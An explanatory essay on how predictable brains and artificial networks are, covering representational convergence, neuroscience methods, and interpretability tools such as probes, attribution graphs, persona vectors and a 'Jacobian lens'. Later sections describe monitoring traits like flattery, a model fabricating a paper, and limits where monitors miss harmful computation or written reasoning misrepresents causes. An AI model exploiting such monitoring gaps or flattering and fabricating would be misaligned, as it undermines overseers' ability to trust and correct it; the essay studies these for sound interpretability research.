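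Neurons are also more varied and complicated than artificial units. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Even the neuron that senses how far a maggot's body has stretched has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. This complexity hinders prediction of single cells more than prediction of average activity.

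Neuromodulators are chemical messengers that spread more widely and act more slowly than those at ordinary synapses. They change how groups of neurons respond over seconds to minutes, so the same wiring can turn the same input into different outputs. In mice, the molecules that different branches of one neuron release can affect whether the animal runs or stops. But because each neuromodulator affects many cells, measuring it can improve many predictions. The closest counterpart in a chatbot may be the instructions an operator adds before a conversation. These also influence every later response, but the operator can read them word for word.

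### Continuous learning, bodies and memory

Biological learning takes anywhere from seconds, as when a person gets used to a smell, to a lifetime. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) contrast this with language models, which are trained for a long period and then used with fixed weights. Fixed weights help prediction because earlier test results still apply to the same model, whereas a person may have learned something since the last test, perhaps from the test itself.

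According to Fellous and colleagues, attempts to make language models learn continually have tended to damage what the models learned earlier. If developers solve this problem, copies of a model will begin to differ as soon as people use them, and testing one copy will gradually become a less reliable way to predict how the others behave.

A body hinders long-range prediction because a person's actions affect what her brain receives next. Turning her head changes what she sees, and speaking may prompt a reply. An observer therefore has to predict her surroundings as well as her brain. But a body also aids prediction by restricting behaviour. A person can be in only one place at a time, and her need for food and sleep creates routines, which is probably one reason why people's locations are so predictable from phone records.

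People also carry memories from one conversation to the next, and an observer rarely knows which memories a question will bring to mind. A chatbot without a memory feature starts each new conversation in the same state.

This simplicity only partly applies to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and often keeping notes. Suppose two copies of an agent maintain the same software, and one writes in its notes that a test is unreliable. When that test fails a week later, the two copies may react differently, even though their weights are identical. A long context can have the same effect within a single task. A developer who evaluates only fresh copies could miss such differences.

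An agent's notes and context are files, so an operator can read, copy and restore them, which nobody can do with a person's memories. The outside world is harder to restore. A developer can replay an agent's run using saved copies of the web pages it visited, but if the agent opens a different page, the developer will have no saved copy to supply. An agent with tools therefore resembles an animal more than a chatbot that answers one question does.

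### Differences of access

Researchers can also do things with an artificial network that they can't do with a brain:

| Operation | Artificial network | Living brain | Use in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Make any number of exact copies | Not possible | Test a copy before anyone relies on the original |
| Reset | Return to any saved state | The same state never recurs exactly | Compare two inputs from the same starting point |
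| Record | Save every activation | Sample some cells, or average over very many | Avoid mistaking unmeasured state for noise |
| Alter | Change any weight or activation exactly | Use drugs, light or electricity, with less precision | Find out which parts cause a behaviour |

Researchers can record activity in far less detail from a brain than from an artificial network. An fMRI signal reflects the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over hundreds of milliseconds, as de Lange and colleagues point out, so the same measurement often fits several theories of what the cells are doing. Even the zebrafish recordings, which cover nearly every neuron, are too slow to capture individual spikes.

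Being able to reset an artificial network greatly reduces the number of trials an experiment needs. Suppose a neuron's spike count has a standard deviation of 4 between trials, and stimulating another cell raises its average by 1. An experimenter would need 128 trials with the stimulation and 128 without it for this effect to be twice its standard error. In an artificial network with repeatable arithmetic, she would need only one run with the stimulation and one without it, though she would still have to try other inputs to learn whether the effect is general.

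To understand a network, someone with complete access to it still has to work out which activations matter. A network with 80 layers that passes 8,000 numbers from each layer to the next produces 640,000 activations per token, or 640 million for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Most users of commercial models don't have complete access.

The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* suggests using this access to alter AI models, as biologists alter laboratory animals, to learn about the brain. How much such experiments reveal depends on how closely the networks resemble the brain.

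### Do the two converge on the same representations?

If brains and artificial networks represented the world in the same way, researchers could use one to predict the other. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found support for this idea in 2021, when they compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. According to the summary by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), GPT-2 XL, which predicts the next token, matched the recordings best and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that predicted words better also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain also relies on prediction to understand language. Untrained models also predicted brain activity surprisingly well.

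In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, because fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for one. Brains face much the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds, so the argument applies to them too.

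Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by listing each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and measuring how much the two lists overlapped. If a picture's two lists each contain ten neighbours and share four, its score is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. When language models were given captions and vision models the matching pictures, better language models also had neighbour lists that overlapped more with those of the vision models.

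Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate such comparisons. Many similarity measures give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Suppose two unrelated layers have a 0.1% chance of looking similar, and that the pairs are independent. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, so the chance of at least one false match is about 13%. With 48 layers each, there are 2,304 pairs and the chance is about 90%.

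To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs, for example by matching captions with the wrong pictures, to see what scores arise by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at matching distances, which supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also found some convergence among networks that predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks. It was clearest among networks with similar designs, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the hypothesis to brains.

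The evidence from brain recordings has a different weakness. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned individual samples at random to training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other for reasons largely unrelated to language. Hadidi and colleagues tested a baseline that treated moments close together as similar and contained no information about words. It matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets, and accounted for over 80%, over 50% and nearly 100% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained.

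With whole passages, sentences or stories reserved for testing, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above it. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of one of the datasets, found that the untrained model explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and position in the passage explained. Those two features and a fixed list of numbers for each word also largely accounted for the trained model's success. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

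*Open reviews* (2025), which assesses the preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' study, accepts the correction but warns against applying it to the whole field. The three datasets had only five to ten participants each, and many other studies had avoided the random split. One of those studies, with about 100 participants, also found that models that predict words better match the brain better. Hadidi and colleagues say that their paper is not a criticism of the whole field, and confirmed that language models predict brain activity better than fixed word representations.

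Newer results suggest that the resemblance between language models and brains is real but hard to interpret. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that it holds under other measures of similarity and appears only in models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, differences in how surprising the words were did not explain which layers matched the brain best. This counts against word prediction as the main reason for the match. A model and a brain could both track the meanings of words while processing them in very different ways.

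An artificial network can learn the same task as a brain without developing the same representation. Mammals, for example, have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Earlier studies reported that artificial networks develop similar units when trained to track position. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on this task. Most tracked position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed any grid-like units.

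Whether the networks developed grid-like units depended on how the programmers encoded positions in the training targets. In one search of 1,086 training runs, only one run produced grid-like units that met the comparison standard, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seeds did not. Schaeffer and colleagues had concentrated on settings known to produce grid cells, so their sample probably overstates how common such units are. But these networks learned only one task, so the result doesn't refute the argument that learning many tasks leads to convergence.

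### Similar representations in new conditions

Even a close match between two representations doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how the rest of the system uses them. Suppose two systems represent the animal and the background of every photograph identically. In the familiar photographs, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. One system answers "cow" when it detects the cow, and the other when it detects the grass. They agree on all the familiar photographs but give different answers for a cow on a beach, although they still represent that photograph identically.

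Researchers also compare representations using a limited set of inputs and usually report an average. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such correlations can't establish what an internal state represents, since the state may track something that merely accompanies the feature it is thought to represent. Small differences between representations can also lead to very different behaviour. Two systems may both rank the husky as the animal most similar to a wolf, but one may place the two animals much closer together. A rule to avoid anything sufficiently wolf-like could then make that system avoid huskies while the other doesn't.

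*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for the parts of human brain responses that language models fail to predict. Two themes stood out: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved its match to the brain responses. The recordings involved only stories, so other kinds of text might reveal other differences.

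Representations still affect behaviour. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their general language-modelling performance high. Across more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than matched models without this training. The result suggests that the representations shared with brains are useful, but it doesn't show that a model with them will act like a person. A more direct test would compare models and people in situations where their behaviour seems most likely to differ.

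### Should neuroscience set expectations for AI?

Some people argue that researchers should expect to understand large artificial networks in roughly the way they understand brains, unless they have a specific reason to expect otherwise. They compare this to how a forecaster starts from how often similar events happen and then adjusts for the details of the case. The brain seems a better starting point than ordinary software because brains and artificial networks both learn and both spread information across huge numbers of units.

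Vision provides the best support for this view. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in cats' visual system respond to increasingly complex features, from lines to whole images. Networks that recognise objects use a simplified version of this scheme. The neuroscientist Jenelle Feather told Quanta Magazine that current AI models are much more similar to parts of the brain than any earlier models were.

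Critics reply that a network can resemble a brain more than it resembles other software and still require different methods. Researchers can routinely read all the connection strengths in an artificial network and calculate how a small change in each would affect its output, but nobody can do either for a human brain. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an article in The Transmitter, says that much recent progress in AI has moved away from neuroscience and that transformers are strikingly unlike brains because they lack internal dynamics. Thomas Naselaris, another neuroscientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, compared using one poorly understood system to explain the other to "the myopic leading the myopic", though he still sees much to gain from the comparison.

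The critics have the better argument about how far understanding can go. Much of the difficulty in neuroscience comes from limited access to the brain, so a forecast based on brains alone would overestimate how hard artificial networks are to understand. For example, a language model's weights and code have no gap like the one in the roundworm's wiring diagram, which omits signals that bypass the synapses.

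Neuroscience is a better guide to the mistakes researchers are likely to make. A flaw in the test can inflate a score, as the brain recordings showed, and a unit that seems to respond to cows may be responding to grass. Full access to a network makes such mistakes easier to check for but doesn't prevent them.

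## Does understanding the inside of a network make its behaviour more predictable?

Researchers who can read every activation in a network can try to explain its behaviour as well as record it. This research is called interpretability. Researchers can get better at explaining a network's behaviour without getting better at predicting it, and the reverse is also possible.

### Prediction without explanation, and explanation without prediction

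Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the model predicted later positions very accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to work out the gravitational forces, its answers made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. The model had learned separate rules that worked for the solar systems in its training data, but not the single principle behind them all.

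A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, is well understood but can be hard to predict. Physicists know its equations exactly, but its large swings are chaotic, so even an observer who measures the starting angles almost perfectly can't forecast its position for long.

The observer still understands the pendulum, at least by a criterion that Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The observer knows without solving any equations that small swings will be regular, and that the lower rod will never flip over if the pendulum starts with too little energy to lift it over the top. She can make this second prediction for starting angles that nobody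 has tried, even though she can't predict the pendulum's position.

An explanation helps prediction most in cases that have not been tested. Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which stacked circles on circles, predicted the positions of the planets well for a thousand years, and The Transmitter notes that Newton's theory was barely more accurate. But Newton's law also explained falling apples and the tides.

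This suggests a test for explanations of brains and artificial networks. An explanation should predict how the system responds to inputs or interventions that researchers did not use to develop it. An intervention is a deliberate change inside the system, such as silencing a neuron or altering an activation. If the goal is better forecasts, the explanation should also predict more accurately than a model that uses only inputs and outputs.

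Log loss can measure how much looking inside a model improves predictions of its behaviour. Suppose a calibrated forecaster who sees only the questions gives a model a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. Her average loss is 0.88 bits. If the model's activations let her separate the two thirds of questions it has a 95% chance of getting right from the third it has a 20% chance of getting right, her loss falls to 0.43 bits. But the activations have added nothing if someone could have sorted the questions equally well by reading them.

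### Is there a short explanation to find?

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people can understand the program far better than the weights, because people can only grasp compact explanations. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot that matters.

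Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks with human-like abilities have a compact description, because much of what such networks must know follows from no general principle. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Networks that classify everyday photographs can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't make sense of even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how both networks and brains learn, what objective they learn from and how their parts are arranged. Scaling laws, which make predictions from how a network is trained, forecast average loss well but particular abilities much less reliably.

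The argument about compression is strongest against explanations complete enough to replace the network, but a forecaster may need much less. Worden, who argues that no tractable theory of a large network is possible, uses a steam locomotive as an example of a partial theory. The locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves its rails, so engineers don't have to consider what it would do on a beach. Worden thinks large neural networks allow no general statements of this kind, and interpretability researchers are in effect looking for counterexamples.

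Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists now face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. An older, mostly linear model of a neuron in the visual system lets a scientist see at once that more light in the excitatory part of the neuron's field of view will increase its response. Artificial networks predict the responses of such neurons more accurately, but the function they have learned is hard to discern from their weights. She applies this trade-off to models of what neurons compute, not to all of neuroscience. She also holds that a model's intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and knowledge, so better tools for studying networks might weaken the trade-off.

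Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, discuss Centaur and the network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex. They warn that using such models without understanding them would replace one black box with another, but they think researchers can find mechanisms inside the models and then test whether brains use them too. Even a mechanism that turns out to be absent from the brain could suggest a useful experiment.

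### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Neuroscientists rarely know the right explanation in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and treated a transistor switching on as a spike.

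They then applied standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some were necessary for only one game | They perform simple operations that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the screen | A few seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of those examined was directly involved in setting the brightness |
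| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences | Other influences that engineers know exist |
| Summarise the activity of all transistors | Components that followed the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | How the chip carries out instructions |

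In the removal experiment, 1,565 transistors made no difference, and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. A researcher might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors", but this explanation would probably fail if she tested a fourth game that used the same operations.

None of the methods revealed the chip's basic cycle of fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, carrying it out and storing the result. An engineer who knows this cycle can predict that a program to add 2 and 3 will produce 5 without tracking any transistors, whereas the simulation has to calculate every step to predict the same result.

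Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences between the chip and a brain. Neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and brains have redundancy that a small chip lacks. Brain areas may also be more specialised, in which case studying what individual neurons respond to would make more sense. The experiment was also limited to the start-up of three games. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

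They reply that they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. It is right to ask for evidence from anyone who thinks they do, but the study can't show how often the methods mislead neuroscientists. It does show that a method can find clear, repeatable patterns without revealing how a system works. This warning also applies to AI research because, according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, some researchers have brought many of the same tools to artificial networks and others have reinvented them.

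### Explanations of brains that predicted something new

Some explanations of brains that were developed for one set of observations have also worked for another. Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual system helped explain other sensory areas of the cortex. Drift-diffusion models, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, first described how people make simple choices. They later also accounted for the gradually rising activity of single neurons in the parietal cortex.

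The fruit fly provides more direct tests. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of its visual system agreed with earlier recordings, even though it wasn't trained on any. Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the whole brain correctly predicted which neurons real flies need in order to start feeding.

The network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex also predicted responses to new kinds of images, but Serre and Pavlick argue that it does not reveal how the cortex computes those responses. Its weights do contain information about the types, shapes and connections of neurons, which might help researchers begin to find out.

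### Probes

The simplest way to use a network's internals for forecasting is a probe, a small predictor that reads activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions and saves its activations just before each answer. She labels each set of activations according to whether the answer turned out to be correct, then fits a formula such as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

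Here $w \cdot a$ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a fitted weight, and $b$ is one more fitted number. If the total in the brackets is 2, the forecast is an 88% chance of a correct answer, and if it is −1, the chance is 27%. She could build a similar probe to predict which answer the model will give. She has to test either probe on questions she didn't use to fit its weights.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes activations that might help forecast the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The researchers describe the model's internal activity in terms of "features", patterns that often correspond to a concept a person would recognise. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a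 question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but tends not to answer one about an unknown name. When the researchers altered these features, the model answered questions about unknown names or declined to answer questions about familiar ones.

An observer could use these features to predict whether the model will attempt an answer, but they are a less reliable sign that the answer will be correct. In one case, the model recognised an author's name and made up a paper by that person. A probe that relied on familiarity would have correctly predicted that the model would answer, but wrongly predicted that the answer would be true.

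It is also unclear how much activations improve predictions over using the question alone. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model may be estimating whether it can answer from how familiar the name is, and an outsider could make a similar estimate. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct would justify the extra access only if it beat Zhou and colleagues' assessors, which used only the demands of each question. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that predictors using only the input can be hard to beat.

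### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a network to one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a set of features to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. Ordinary units often respond to several unrelated things, so features are usually easier to interpret. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used 30 million, of which only a tiny fraction are active at any time.
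2. Run the model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Add a correction, called an error node, wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the later ones, and remove those with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes while reducing the behaviour it explains by 20%.
4. Group and label the remaining features, form a hypothesis about what they do, and test it by changing them in the original model.

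Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input $h_t$ to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units of input from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and 1 from everything else. The graph then implies that removing the Texas features would halve the input.

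In a similar case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how it answered. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

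This is evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But anyone who knows American geography could have predicted the original answer without a graph. The graph was useful for predicting what would happen when the researchers changed the model's internals. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs has no way to represent those changes.

Some explanations also worked in very different contexts. The sum 36 + 59 activated a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, where the model was predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their explanation implied. In another experiment, features found with an English prompt made the model give synonyms instead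 of antonyms in French and Chinese, but the researchers had to raise those features to six times their normal activation.

Attribution graphs can also reveal words several tokens before the model writes them. When Haiku had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote the next line. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

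A much bigger problem is that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time without graphs. Even if graphs made her perfect on a quarter of the prompts, her overall accuracy would rise only to 77.5%, assuming those prompts were no easier than the others. A trained researcher also usually takes one or two hours to understand a graph.

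Tests across many prompts show the method's accuracy better than selected cases do. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of a small 18-layer model entirely with features. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence. They also ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first affected the second, once using the effect predicted by the graph and once using the effect measured when they switched the first feature off. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are informative but far from exact. The effects of a change also diverged further from the predictions with each additional layer.

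Graphs can miss the most important step when it depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose option B because certain features marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The method also did badly when a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

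A developer would most want help predicting how a model will respond to such unusual requests. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no danger with their method is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss the relevant computation.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can sometimes change a model's behaviour by moving its activations in a particular direction. Serre and Pavlick describe a direction for antonyms that turns "good" into "bad", and another for Spanish that turns "good" into "bueno". These directions work across different contexts, so researchers can use them to predict the effects of new interventions, at least for simple tasks.

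Persona vectors apply the same idea to traits of character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human judgements, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of a trait. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without trait}}$$

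A developer can monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activations point along the trait's persona vector $v$, or suppress it by subtracting some of $v$. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also proposed using them to predict how training data will shift a model's character.

To make such a forecast, a developer can compare the answers in the training data with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. Suppose the model's own answers have an average score of 1.0 along a vector for flattery. If the answers in one dataset average 1.1 and those in another 3.0, she would expect the second dataset to make the model more flattering. She can make this comparison before any fine-tuning.

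A person or another language model could also detect the flattery by reading the second dataset. Persona vectors would be more valuable if they could warn of problems in text that looks harmless or whose wider effects are hard to foresee, as in emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' forecasts from activations are encouraging, but they covered only data already known to cause misalignment. A stricter test would use new datasets, some harmful and some not, and compare the vector's forecasts with a reader's and with the results of short trial runs of fine-tuning, which are a strong alternative because they measure the change directly.

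The traits that vectors cover depend on which ones people think to look for. Later researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology, and found that they could combine the vectors. Such a set could still miss an undesirable trait outside the Big Five.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for many concepts at once. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages the effects of activations on later outputs over many contexts. In outline,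 it calculates

$$\bar{J} = \text{average over contexts of } \frac{\partial\,(\text{later outputs})}{\partial\,(\text{activations})}$$

If a pattern of activations usually makes the model more likely to mention rabbits later, the lens would associate that pattern with rabbits, even if the word hasn't appeared yet.

Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in the brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. A forecaster needs to know whether the J-space reveals what the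 model will do, which doesn't require settling whether anything in a language model is conscious.

A model's written reasoning often helps an observer predict its behaviour, but it can omit or misrepresent what caused that behaviour. The lens could help with this weakness because it can pick up a concept that the model hasn't written down. But automatic processing outside the J-space can also affect behaviour, so finding no trace of a harmful intention in the J-space would not rule out a harmful action.

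Averaging over contexts can also hide effects. Suppose a pattern of activations makes the answer "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the probability of "yes" in every context. To predict the answer in one context, a forecaster would have to measure the effect there.

An observer with a copy of the model can also learn which words it will write by letting it finish. The lens improves on this only if it predicts the behaviour with less computation, or reveals a concept that affects later decisions without appearing in the text. As with probes, the lens should be tested on new prompts and compared with a predictor that is given everything the model has written so far.
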